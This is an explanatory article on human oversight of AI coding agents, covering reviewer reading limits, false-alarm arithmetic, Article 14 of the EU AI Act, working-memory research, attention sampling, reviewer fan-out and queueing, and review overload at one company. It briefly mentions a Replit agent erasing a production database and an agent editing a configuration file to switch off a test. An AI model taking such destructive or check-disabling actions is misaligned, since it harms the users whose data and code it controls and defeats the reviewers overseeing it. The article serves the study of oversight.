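# Human oversight of large AI systems under limited attention and cognitive load

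## What reviewers of AI systems are asked to do

Human oversight of AI means limiting what an AI system may do, approving or refusing its actions, checking its results and stopping it when it goes wrong. A reviewer is anyone who does some of this, whether as a job or alongside other work. With most current tools, the person who wants a task done also has to supervise the AI doing it, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.

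Reviewers of older AI systems had the fairly contained job of checking whether a single prediction or risk score was right. Reviewing an agent is a much larger job. An agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions with tools, such as running commands or editing files, to pursue a goal a user has given it. A program that only completes the line of code a programmer is typing is not an agent. The change in the reviewer's job is perhaps most visible in software engineering, so most of the examples that follow are coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

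A coding agent works in a loop. When a user makes a request, such as repairing a failing test, a large language model either answers or calls a tool, which might open a file or run the test. The tool's result goes back to the model, which then calls another tool or gives its final answer. Each pass through the loop is a step. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex in their daily work. Requests took an average of 8.8 model calls, 10.8 tool calls and 4.3 minutes. The median request had two tool calls, but one in a hundred had 113 or more.

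The reviewer works from the trace, the readable record of the agent's steps, messages and stated reasons. It can include the plan, every tool the agent chose, the exact arguments it passed to each, and any exchanges with other agents.

### Four kinds of oversight work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers and sorted their oversight work into four kinds by when it happens.

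Before handing over a task, a developer can set limits on the agent. Dhanorkar and colleagues call this a priori control. The developer decides how much the agent may do without asking, bars it from certain code libraries, puts deletion on a deny list, and keeps a file that describes the project and gives standing instructions. These rules carry over from one task to the next.

In co-planning, the developer and the agent draft a plan for the task at hand. The developer questions and corrects it, sometimes writing the crucial fragment of code by hand to show the agent what they want. Much of the effort goes into splitting the job into pieces small enough to test separately. Small pieces touch few files, which makes them easier to check later.

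In real-time monitoring, the reviewer reads the agent's action log or the model's stated reasoning as it appears. The reviewer looks for loops and departures from the plan, and pauses or stops the agent if something seems wrong.

In post hoc review, after the agent's run has ended, the reviewer reads a diff (a display of the changed lines), runs tests, perhaps has a second model judge the work, and sends the agent back to fix any problems. The aim is a correct result reached by acceptable means. The reviewer has to check the means as well as the output because an agent can produce the right output for the wrong reasons, which the reviewer cannot detect from the output alone.

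The interviewers asked specifically about work before, during and after a run, so the division partly reflects their questions, and they describe it as an organising device. The division is still useful because the kinds of work make different demands on attention. People can set limits and argue over plans while nothing is running, but they have to monitor a run at the machine's pace. They can postpone review, although output accumulates in the meantime.

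### Output speed and reading speed

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for supervising several coding agents at once, reports that coding agents produce 33.9 to 46.8 tokens a second, while adults read about 5.3. A token is the unit in which a language model produces text, on average about three quarters of an English word. The original studies support both figures, but each figure measures something narrower than the comparison suggests.

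The reading figure comes from Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, a meta-analysis of 190 studies with 18,573 participants. The average silent reading rate for English non-fiction was 238 words a minute, and most adults fell between 175 and 300. Converting the average takes two divisions:

238 words a minute ÷ 0.75 words a token ≈ 317 tokens a minute ≈ 5.3 tokens a second

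The output figures are medians from Zhu and colleagues, 46.8 for Claude and 33.9 for Codex, and individual steps varied widely around both. They divided the tokens in each step by the time from the last input to the last output, which includes the wait before the first token and so lowers the figures. Without that wait, the Codex median rises to 61.3.

By these figures, an agent writes roughly six to nine times as fast as a person reads. Even a person who skims cannot keep up. Brysbaert describes an older scheme by the reading researcher Carver, who put skimming for ideas at 450 words a minute and scanning for particular words at 650. The scanning rate is about 14 tokens a second, less than half the Codex median.

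The ratio overstates the mismatch in two ways. First, the output counts include the model's internal reasoning, which reviewers can't read because both products encrypt it in their logs. This reasoning made up about two fifths of all output tokens for Codex. Second, an agent does not write continuously. Generation took about 41% of request time, and running tools took nearly all the rest.

A fairer comparison uses a whole request. The totals in *TraceLab* imply about 520 output tokens a step, so an average request of 8.8 steps produces some 4,600 tokens, or 3,450 words. (Long and colleagues cite a similar figure from Anthropic, about 3,200 words for each user task.) Reading 3,450 words at Brysbaert's average rate takes between 14 and 15 minutes. Excluding the two fifths that would be hidden reasoning, if the Codex share holds for Claude too, the reading still takes between eight and nine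 minutes, compared with the 4.3 minutes the agent took to complete the request.

Even this probably overstates how well a reviewer can keep up. Output tokens exclude what the agent read, and the median step took in 875 fresh tokens, such as file contents and command results, and put out 214. A reviewer will need at least some of that input to judge whether an edit was right. The reading rate also applies to ordinary prose read once through. Carver's estimate for reading closely enough to pass a test was 200 words a minute, and neither Brysbaert nor Zhu and colleagues measured how fast people read code.

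Reviewers don't have to read as fast as an agent writes, because the agent waits once it has finished. In the recorded sessions, human time made up 64% of the total, even with every idle gap capped at one hour. But the median pause before a person's next message was 1.4 minutes, which is enough time to read about 330 words. That may cover what an agent writes for a short request, but it covers only about a tenth of what it writes for an average one, and the person also had to think and type in that time. Much of what agents write in longer runs therefore very likely goes unread, at least among these 43 developers.

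### Hits, misses and false alarms

Reviewers read the trace to judge whether an action is dangerous. Flagging a dangerous action is a hit, and letting it through is a miss. Flagging a safe action is a false alarm, and letting it through is correct. The same terms apply when an automatic monitor does the flagging.

The base rate is the share of all actions that are dangerous. The hit rate is the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer catches, and the miss rate is the share the reviewer does not catch. The false alarm rate is the share of safe actions that the reviewer flags.

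Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and 10 of them are dangerous, a base rate of 1%. The reviewer has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%. These numbers are invented for the example.

| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous action | 9 hits | 1 miss | 10 |
| Sound action | 99 false alarms | 891 correct passes | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

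This reviewer judges nine actions in ten correctly, whichever kind they are, and yet only 9 of the 108 flags point at real danger. That is one in twelve. The reason is the sheer number of sound actions, since a small share of 990 is still far more than 10. With b for the base rate, h for the hit rate and f for the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is:

(b × h) ÷ (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

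The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the base rate. If 100 of the 1,000 actions were dangerous, the same reviewer would produce 90 hits and 90 false alarms, so half the flags would be correct. To reach that proportion at a base rate of 1%, the reviewer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 10% to about 0.9% without losing any hits. That is hard because the easy way to reduce false alarms is to require stronger evidence before flagging, which also lets more dangerous actions through.

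Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a reviewer's performance. The reviewer in the table is right about 900 actions out of 1,000, while someone who approves everything without looking is right about 990 and stops none of the bad ones. Accuracy also counts both kinds of error equally, although a false alarm takes only the time needed to look again and a miss can lead to the loss of a production database, as happened when an agent from the software company Replit erased one. Anyone claiming that a reviewer or a monitor works therefore needs to give its hit rate and false alarm rate, along with the base rate needed to calculate how likely a flag is to be correct.

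### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law requires part of this work. The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its Article 14 covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category the Act defines by area of use. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers (the companies that put a system on the market) to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

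The article then sets out what the people assigned to oversight must be in a position to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output
- interpret the output correctly
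- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it puts out
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar

For remote biometric identification, two competent people must also confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

These requirements are not yet binding. Those for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026 (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). Shortly before that date, the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities in its recitals. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

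Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the new dates apply to the part of the Act containing Article 14. Annex III includes recruitment, creditworthiness, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and the regulated products include medical devices, toys and lifts. Article 14 would therefore probably cover an agent that screens job applicants, but probably not a general coding assistant. A high-risk system already on the market when its date arrives comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, though systems for public authorities have separate terms.

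Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act names. The Act requires providers only to enable awareness of it, and a reviewer who is aware of the bias may still have 3,450 words to read in four minutes. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the clause, argues that the focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and questions how anyone would enforce a duty of awareness. Article 14 does not limit how much output one person may have to follow or set a hit rate for that person to reach. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that governance frameworks in general specify what overseers must be able to do but include little on whether a person can realistically do it at each decision.

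## Working memory, chunking and cognitive load

Even a reviewer with time to read everything has to hold some of it in working memory, the small store for information a person is currently using. Reviewers rely on it to remember what one function returns while reading another that calls it, or to compare an agent's latest step with a plan from ten steps earlier. Psychologists have tried to estimate its capacity since the 1950s, and their results differ partly because they measured different things.

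### Seven items or four chunks

The best-known estimate of memory capacity comes from the American psychologist George Miller, who wrote in 1956 of a "magical number seven, plus or minus two". The number describes memory span, the longest list a person can repeat in order straight after hearing it, which for most adults is about seven digits, letters or words. Miller did not present seven as a fixed capacity. According to *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001), the number was probably a rhetorical device, and Miller himself suspected a coincidence. He was more interested in chunking, which means grouping several items and remembering them as one unit.

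Cowan reviewed later experiments and found a smaller limit, about four chunks on average. In a memory span test, people can silently rehearse the list and group items, so the experimenter can't tell how many chunks the seven items amount to. Cowan therefore looked for experiments that prevented grouping and rehearsal. Some overwhelmed people with a large array of items, or directed their attention elsewhere while a list played. Others made people repeat a single word throughout, which blocks rehearsal. He also looked for sudden drops in performance as the number of items rose, and found that people became markedly slower or less accurate beyond about four.

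The two numbers are compatible. People can repeat about seven items when rehearsal and grouping help them, and hold about four chunks without that help. A reviewer reading code can rehearse and group what they read, so neither number measures how many functions or files one person can review.

Cowan also excluded tasks in which the items stay visible during recall, because people can then fill the store, use its contents and refill it. Most review is like this, since the diff and the trace stay on the screen. The limit therefore matters mainly when a reviewer has to relate several things at once, and less for the total amount of reading. Live monitoring is probably harder. Watching an action log for loops is similar to another group of tasks Cowan excluded, in which people compare each new item with one several places back. He excluded these because the constant updating also uses up capacity.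 They are difficult even when the comparison goes back only three items.

### What a chess master remembers

Cowan defines a chunk as a collection of concepts that are strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with the other chunks in use, a definition he relates to ideas Herbert Simon discussed in 1974. The size of a chunk therefore depends on what the person already knows. In an example Cowan adapts from Miller, someone who recognises FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS in the letters "fbicbsibmirs" has four chunks to remember instead of twelve letters.

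Simon had already tried to measure chunks in chess players. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) tested a master, a strong club player (Class A) and a beginner. The players looked at each position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory on an empty board. Some positions came from real games between advanced players. Others had the pieces from a real position scattered over the board at random.

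The middle-game positions had 24 to 26 pieces and the end-game positions 12 to 15. The table gives averages for the first attempt at the real positions.

| | Master | Class A player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces placed correctly, middle game | about 16 | about 8 | about 4 |
| Pieces placed correctly, end game | about 8 | about 7 | about 4 |
| Pieces per chunk, middle game | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
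| Chunks recalled, middle game | 7.7 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

On the random positions, playing strength made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master had evidently done better on real positions because he recognised familiar arrangements, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remembered each as a unit, not because he had a better memory in general.

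Chase and Simon filmed the players and timed the gaps between placements to find where one chunk ended and the next began. They treated a pause of more than two seconds as a boundary. Pieces that a player put down in quick succession tended to defend one another, stand side by side or share a colour and type. For pieces separated by a longer pause, most of these relations occurred about as often as expected by chance. Chase and Simon suggested that working memory holds only a label for each chunk, and that the player uses this label to retrieve the pieces from long-term memory in a fraction of a second.

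They had predicted that the three players would recall the same number of chunks and that the master's would be larger, but the master also recalled more chunks. They suggested that he might have organised chunks into larger structures, or filled in part of the board from general knowledge of how such positions look. Three players are also a very small sample, and Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, later concluded that skill does affect memory for random boards. The large advantage on real positions is the safer finding, since the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had already found it in earlier work.

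A reviewer who knows a codebase probably has an advantage similar to the chess master's. A newcomer sees thirty lines, while the maintainer recognizes the usual retry loop and has only one thing to remember. But this only works if the code takes a familiar form. An agent can write code that runs correctly but ignores every convention of the project, and to the maintainer this may be closer to a random board. The master also complained that he couldn't make sense of positions taken from the middle of an exchange of pieces. A half-finished restructuring of a program might cause the same trouble.

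Expertise can also mislead. After placing the groups they remembered well, the players often seemed to infer where the remaining pieces should be, and the master did this most. A reviewer could similarly remember the usual retry loop and miss that the agent left out the limit on retries. This is an inference from chess. Rebuilding a position is a different task from finding a defect, and programming skill may help more with one than with the other.

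### Variables that have to be considered together

Reviewers also have to work out how the parts of a change affect one another. Halford and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, used statistical interactions to test how many variables people can relate at once. Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. If a cache speeds up a program on large files and slows it down on small ones, there is a two-way interaction between caching and file size. If that pattern reverses on another operating system, the interaction is three-way, and describing the cache's effect requires considering all three variables together. Halford and colleagues chose interactions because people can't easily split such problems into smaller ones.

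The participants were 30 academics, according to an announcement by the University of Queensland (2005). They were given incomplete descriptions of interactions shown in sets of bar graphs and had to complete each description to match its graphs. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions. On five-way interactions, the participants did no better than chance.

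The participants apparently had the graphs in front of them the whole time. If so, being able to look back saves people from storing the material, but they still have to relate the variables to one another. An access rule might depend on a user's role, region, account age, payment status and device. A reviewer who tries to judge the whole rule at once is attempting something like a five-way interaction. Writing out the cases and testing each separately would avoid the problem but take longer.

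Halford's limit of four variables applies to relating things, while Cowan's limit of four chunks applies to storing them. Cowan names Halford among the psychologists who think storage and processing have separate limits. The matching numbers could be another coincidence, like Miller's sevens.

### Cognitive load theory

Educational psychologists have built a theory of teaching, cognitive load theory, on these limits. Cognitive load is the demand that a task places on working memory, and the theory concerns what happens when that demand exceeds working memory's capacity. In *Cognitive Load Theory, Learning Difficulty, and Instructional Design* (1994), Sweller describes knowledge as a collection of schemas, structures that organise information according to how a person will deal with it. Someone with a schema for trees can remember a tree without having to remember its thousands of leaves and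 branches. Sweller says that Miller's term "chunk" would do as well as "schema". With practice, people learn to apply a schema without deliberate thought, which frees working memory for other things.

Cognitive load theory distinguishes intrinsic load, which comes from the material itself, from extraneous load, which comes from how it is presented. In code review, dependencies between parts of a change would add intrinsic load, while having to match a diff in one window with the agent's explanation in another would add extraneous load.

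Both kinds depend on element interactivity, which is how much a person has to process elements together to understand them. Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023) give examples from chemistry and algebra in *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*. Learning the symbols of the chemical elements is difficult because there are so many, but a student can learn each one separately, so interactivity is low. Solving 3x = 9 involves only 15 symbols, counting every line of the working, but a beginner has to consider them all together. Chen, Paas and Sweller count 28 interacting elements for a beginner solving a/b = c for a, and one for an expert, who retrieves the whole solution from memory.

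The number of changed lines is therefore a poor guide to the cognitive load of a review. Forty unrelated spelling corrections make a long diff that is tedious but simple to review, while a three-line change to the way two processes share a file may need far more thought.

Presentation can greatly change the number of elements a person has to process, counted the same way. Chen and colleagues compare two versions of a geometry solution. When the steps are printed separately from the diagram, a student has to process about eight elements, most of them involved in searching for the correct angle. Writing the steps onto the diagram may reduce this to two. This suggests that review tools should put an explanation next to the lines it explains, although the evidence comes from teaching mathematics.

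### A change to six components

Suppose an agent changes six components of an online shop: the basket, discounts, tax, payments, receipts and refunds. In one version of the task, it corrects a misspelt error message in each component. The corrections don't affect one another, so the reviewer makes six checks and can forget each one before starting the next.

In another version, the agent changes the unit for prices from pounds to whole pence, and every component exchanges prices with every other. Any two components can now disagree. If payments sends 500, meaning pence, and refunds still works in pounds, a £5 order leads to a £500 refund. The number of pairs among n components is:

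n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 = 6 × 5 ÷ 2 = 15

The reviewer has 15 relations to check, compared with six checks for the spelling corrections. The number of pairs also grows much faster than the number of components. Doubling the components from six to twelve would raise the number of pairs from 15 to 66.

Now suppose the reviewer knows the project's convention that every component stores and sends prices in pence and converts them to pounds only for display. If the components all follow this convention, they all exchange prices in the same unit, so the reviewer can check each one against a single rule without comparing them with each other.

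| What the reviewer faces | Checks needed | What the reviewer holds in mind for each check |
|---|---|---|
| Six independent corrections | 6 | one component |
| A shared unit, convention unknown | 15 | two components |
| A shared unit, convention known | 6 | one component and the rule |

A reviewer can check the 15 relations one pair at a time and tick them off on paper, so they do not amount to a load of 15. The load is higher when a question doesn't divide into pairs. For example, the discount, tax, payment and refund code may together determine whether a customer who returns one item from a discounted order gets the right amount back. Checking those components two at a time might not reveal an error, and Halford's participants began to struggle with four interacting variables.

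A known pattern also leaves out details that a reviewer may need to check. All six components could follow the pence convention while the tax component rounds each item and the receipts component rounds the total, so that the two differ by a penny. A reviewer who thinks of the whole change as "the pence convention" may not think to look at rounding.

### Disputes over the limit

Psychologists disagree about what kind of limit working memory has. On one account, it has a fixed number of slots, and a person loses whatever doesn't fit. On another, it is a resource divided among everything a person is trying to remember, so each additional item makes memory of the others less precise. In a typical experiment, people see several coloured squares and then report the exact colour of one. The slot account predicts that, once the slots are full, people will either remember the colour fairly well or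 guess. The shared-resource account predicts that their answers will stray further from the true colour as the number of squares rises.

If working memory is a set of slots, an overloaded reviewer forgets one of the six components entirely and might notice the gap. If it is a shared resource, the reviewer has a vague idea of all six, which could feel like having checked them.

Cowan lists seven views opposed to his own. One is that time, rather than the number of items, limits short-term memory. Another is that each type of material has its own limit. A third, which Cowan suggests may be the default view in the field, is that limits exist but are completely specific to the task. If this third view is correct, experiments with letters and dots reveal little about how many parts of a program a reviewer can keep in mind. Building a review tool around the number four would be a mistake. The weaker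 claim, that people can relate only a few unfamiliar things at once, has better support, because Cowan's review and Halford's experiment reached it by quite different methods.

### Measuring cognitive load

Cognitive load theory has a measurement problem, which Chen and colleagues largely acknowledge. The number of elements in a task depends on what the person already knows, which nobody can measure precisely. They describe their counts as estimates, useful mainly for comparing tasks that differ greatly, and say that most of their examples come from well-structured subjects such as mathematics. The theory also risks circular reasoning, because when someone finds a task unexpectedly hard, a researcher can always conclude that they knew less than expected and so faced more elements.

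Some of the counts look inconsistent too. Chen and colleagues give a long trigonometric formula a count of one when the student only has to memorise it, reasoning that its parts do not interact. But they count at least 16 interacting elements in a short passage about a genetic syndrome, although much of it is a list of symptoms that a student could surely learn one by one, like the chemical symbols. If specialists can't count elements consistently in a paragraph of prose, a count for an agent's trace will be even rougher.

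The alternative is to ask people how demanding they found a task. The best-known questionnaire for this is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which NASA researchers developed in the 1980s. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own performance, effort and frustration. In the full version, they also compare the six scales in pairs, choosing which of the two contributed more to the workload, and these choices set each scale's weight in the overall score. Many researchers skip this step and average the ratings.

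NASA-TLX is inexpensive and easy to use, but it measures something broader than load on working memory. A reviewer who is bored and rushed can get the same overall score as one who is thinking hard and has plenty of time, so the separate scales are more informative than the total. The ratings also depend on how people remember the task and how they use the scales. Most importantly for oversight, someone who approves everything without reading it could truthfully report low mental demand, little effort and no frustration, so a low score counts in favor of a review tool only if its users also caught the faults.

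### Help that hinders experts

According to Chen and colleagues, beginners learn more from studying worked solutions than from solving the same problems themselves. A beginner solving a problem has to keep the goal in mind while trying steps that may lead nowhere, and a worked solution removes that search. People who already know the subject don't need to search, so the advantage shrinks as knowledge grows and can turn into a disadvantage, a pattern called the expertise reversal effect.

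A line-by-line explanation of a diff could likewise help someone new to the project but give the maintainer more text to read and compare with what they already know. The effect may not carry over fully, because the experiments measured learning, whereas a reviewer's job is to find faults. If it does, giving everyone the same level of explanation would be a bad choice. So would labelling each reviewer a novice or an expert, because the same person may know the payment code well and never have opened the refund code. Hiding explanations until the reviewer asks for them would avoid both problems, provided reviewers can tell when they need one.

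## Dividing attention among many agents

A reviewer who runs several agents at once also has to decide which one to look at. While the reviewer reads one trace, the other agents keep working unwatched. Pilots and control-room operators had the same problem with instruments long before coding agents existed, and much of the research on it goes back to experiments with dials.

### Which dial to look at next

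The human factors researcher John Senders treated attention as a single channel that serves one source of information at a time. In a report for NASA, *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) reviewed decades of experiments on whether people can do two things at once. In one, from 1887, a researcher named Paulhan recited one familiar poem while writing out another, but reciting slowed him down whenever the other task was at all difficult. The report also warns that people often mistake rapid alternation between tasks for doing them at the same time.

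If attention works this way, a person watching several instruments has to keep sampling them in turn. In 1964 Senders proposed that the Nyquist–Shannon theorem from signal processing gives the right sampling rate for each one. To reconstruct a signal whose highest frequency, or bandwidth, is W cycles a second, an observer has to sample it at least 2W times a second. A pointer with a bandwidth of 0.32 cycles a second therefore needs a look about every 1.6 seconds.

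Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, describe how Senders tested this. Five undergraduates watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. Their glance rate rose almost exactly in line with bandwidth:

glances a second = 0.05 + 2.44 × W

In later experiments, with six dials and five high school students, the relation was again nearly a straight line but much flatter:

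glances a second = 0.18 + 0.61 × W

By this line, the students looked at the slowest dial about every five seconds, although once every 17 seconds would have been enough. They looked at the fastest dial about every two seconds, when they should have looked at least once a second. One proposed explanation is that they kept forgetting where the slow pointers were and had to look again, which left less time for the fast ones.

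Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and got results very close to the originals. Their eye tracker also showed that people do not look at regular intervals, which Senders couldn't measure. The students were more likely to look at a dial when its pointer was at certain angles and speeds. Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, tested how people know where to look by having 33 students do half the trials through a moving window that hid everything except the dial they were looking at. Without peripheral vision, the students no longer divided their attention effectively.

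A reviewer can read a dial at a glance, but reading an agent's trace can take minutes. The trace also stays on record, so a reviewer who looks late can still see what happened, though perhaps not in time to stop it. The finding about peripheral vision probably carries over in some form, because a reviewer sees nothing of an agent in a background tab until they open it.

### Salience, effort, expectancy and value

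The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues built bandwidth into a broader model called SEEV, which predicts how likely a person is to look at a given place from four factors. Salience is how much the place stands out. Effort is how far the eyes or head have to move to reach it. Expectancy is how often the person expects something to happen there, which corresponds to Senders's bandwidth. Value is how serious it would be to miss it.

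Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter describe three small experiments in which Fleetwood manipulated four factors using dials. How long people looked at a dial depended on its bandwidth, whether it flashed, the points they could earn from it, and a delay he imposed before they could see it.

Expectancy and value are easy to confuse when the only evidence is where people look. Fitts and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 40 pilots during landings and used the number of looks at an instrument as a measure of its importance. Neville Moray later objected that the pilots may have looked most at the instruments whose pointers moved fastest. Fitts had not recorded the pointers, so nobody could settle the question. Likewise, when software logs which agents a reviewer opens, frequent visits might mean that an agent's work is important, or only that the agent keeps getting stuck.

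Under the model, an agent that stops and sends a notification draws a reviewer's attention because it is salient, and one that fails every few minutes draws it because the reviewer expects another failure. An agent that usually works, runs in a background tab and has write access to the customer database is high on value but low on salience and expectancy, and checking it takes more effort. Reviewers will probably look at it less often than its risk warrants.

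Carbonell, another researcher of that period, modelled how people should choose which instrument to check, given that looking at one delays looking at the others. The risk of leaving an instrument alone is the cost of missing a problem multiplied by the probability that one has arisen, which grows with the time since the last look. The best policy is to look where the risk is highest. Suppose agent A has a 2% chance a minute of an error that costs £100 to fix, and agent B has a 0.1% chance a minute of one that costs £5,000. Neglecting A adds about £2 a minute in expected cost and neglecting B adds about £5, so B deserves more frequent checks even though A fails twenty times as often. Carbonell and colleagues supported the model with an experiment, but later researchers have given it little attention. Applying it to agents would require failure probabilities that reviewers rarely have.

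### How many agents one person can supervise

Researchers who study robot supervision use a simple formula for fan-out, the number of agents one person can keep usefully at work. The formula uses neglect time, which is how long an agent works usefully without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the person then has to spend on it.

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If each agent works for 12 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention, one reviewer can handle four agents, a fan-out of 12 ÷ 4 + 1 = 4. While one agent works, the reviewer has time to give three others 4 minutes each, and the "+ 1" counts the first agent.

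Many agents have short neglect times. A study of 86 deployed systems, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. For the average request that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the agent worked for 4.3 minutes and produced more than eight minutes of reading. That gives a fan-out of about 1.5, so a reviewer who read everything could not keep even two agents busy.

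Developers who keep several sessions going must therefore be reading only part of the output or giving their agents much longer tasks. The main weakness of fan-out as a guide to oversight is that it measures how busy the agents are but not how many faults the reviewer catches. A reviewer who approves everything unread spends only seconds on each interaction, which makes fan-out very high.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer turns to each agent the moment it needs attention and knows at once what it was doing. Cummings and Mitchell, who studied people controlling several drones, accounted for the time a vehicle spends waiting for its operator. An agent may wait because the reviewer is busy with another one, has not noticed that this one needs help, or has to work out what it was doing.

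### Picking up the thread

Noticing and working out are both part of situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley defined as perceiving what is in one's surroundings, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. A reviewer might see that an agent has edited a configuration file, realise that the edit switches off a test, and foresee that the next release will go out untested. A reviewer who looks quickly at each agent in turn may see what each has done without understanding it or anticipating its effects.

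Switching slows people down even in the simplest tasks. Senders and colleagues report experiments in which people responded up to 150 milliseconds late to the second of two signals that came close together. In another, the average response took 187 milliseconds when only one signal was possible and 622 milliseconds when ten were possible. These people only had to react to a signal, whereas a reviewer returning to an agent has to recall the task, the plan and whatever looked suspicious last time, and can expect to take far longer.

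If regaining context takes two minutes, each visit lasts six minutes instead of four, and the fan-out in the example falls to 12 ÷ 6 + 1 = 3. The two minutes are an assumption, but any fixed delay of this kind lengthens short visits by a larger proportion. A two-minute delay makes a twenty-minute review 10% longer and triples the length of a one-minute check.

### Waiting for the reviewer

Agents also get in one another's way. Senders and colleagues suggested analysing divided attention with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, and it gives a clear answer here. Four agents with 12 minutes of work and 4 minutes of attention each fill the reviewer's time exactly, provided that they finish at even intervals. In practice they won't. Suppose instead that both times vary at random around those averages, with many short periods and a few long ones (an exponential distribution), and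 that picking up the thread costs nothing. The probability that none of the four agents needs the reviewer is then:

1 ÷ (1 + 1.33 + 1.33 + 0.89 + 0.30) = 0.21

The terms in the brackets are the relative likelihoods that zero, one, two, three or four agents need attention. The reviewer is busy for the other 79% of the time and finishes a four-minute visit about every five minutes, so each of the four agents gets a visit every 20.2 minutes. In that time, the agent works for 12 minutes, receives attention for 4 and waits for 4.2. The same calculation for other numbers of agents gives this table.

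| Agents | Reviewer's time taken up | Average wait for the reviewer | Agents at work, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 1.0 minutes | 1.4 |
| 4 | 79% | 4.2 minutes | 2.4 |
| 6 | 95% | 9.3 minutes | 2.8 |
| 8 | 99% | 16.3 minutes | 3.0 |

Going from four agents to eight increases the work done by only about a quarter, and each agent then spends more time waiting than working. The reviewer also has almost no free time left, so giving a difficult case extra attention makes everything else wait even longer.

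### When work arrives faster than people can review it

In the table, an agent stops until the reviewer gets to it, which limits the queue. Agents that submit finished work and start on the next task have no such limit. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the condition for keeping up:

volume × time per item ≤ review capacity

Suppose a team has 480 minutes of reviewing time a day, and its agents submit 60 changes a day that each take ten minutes to review. That makes 600 minutes of work, so the backlog grows by 120 minutes a day and reaches 2,400 minutes after 20 working days. By Little's law, the expected wait is the backlog divided by the rate at which people clear it, so a change submitted that day waits 2,400 ÷ 480 = 5 working days.

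Hiring more reviewers would clear this queue, but Naito argues that the fix will not last long if the load keeps growing by a fixed percentage. At 30% a year, doubling review capacity delays overload by ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3 = 2.6 years, and permanently removing 95% of the load delays it by only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth is more effective, since halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left. The mathematics is correct, but how long review load will keep compounding is an open question, and Naito presents the condition itself as an uncalibrated hypothesis.

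How much people need to review also depends on how well a system's doubtful outputs can be separated from its sound ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's output and 29.6% of the other's. Choosing the second system would cut the reviewing by about a quarter, which people could not have predicted from the accuracy figures.

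An overloaded team can keep its queue from growing by skipping items or spending less time on each. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. They searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were on average less likely to be valid. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene among the failures it examines.

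### Code review at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed record of such an overload. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of changes proposed for the shared code, usually merged after a colleague has reviewed it. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

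Output per developer roughly doubled after ten months. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| a human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
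| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month but roughly doubled their approvals without comment. Reviewers had evidently not found more time for careful review, although they may have read the changes they approved without comment.

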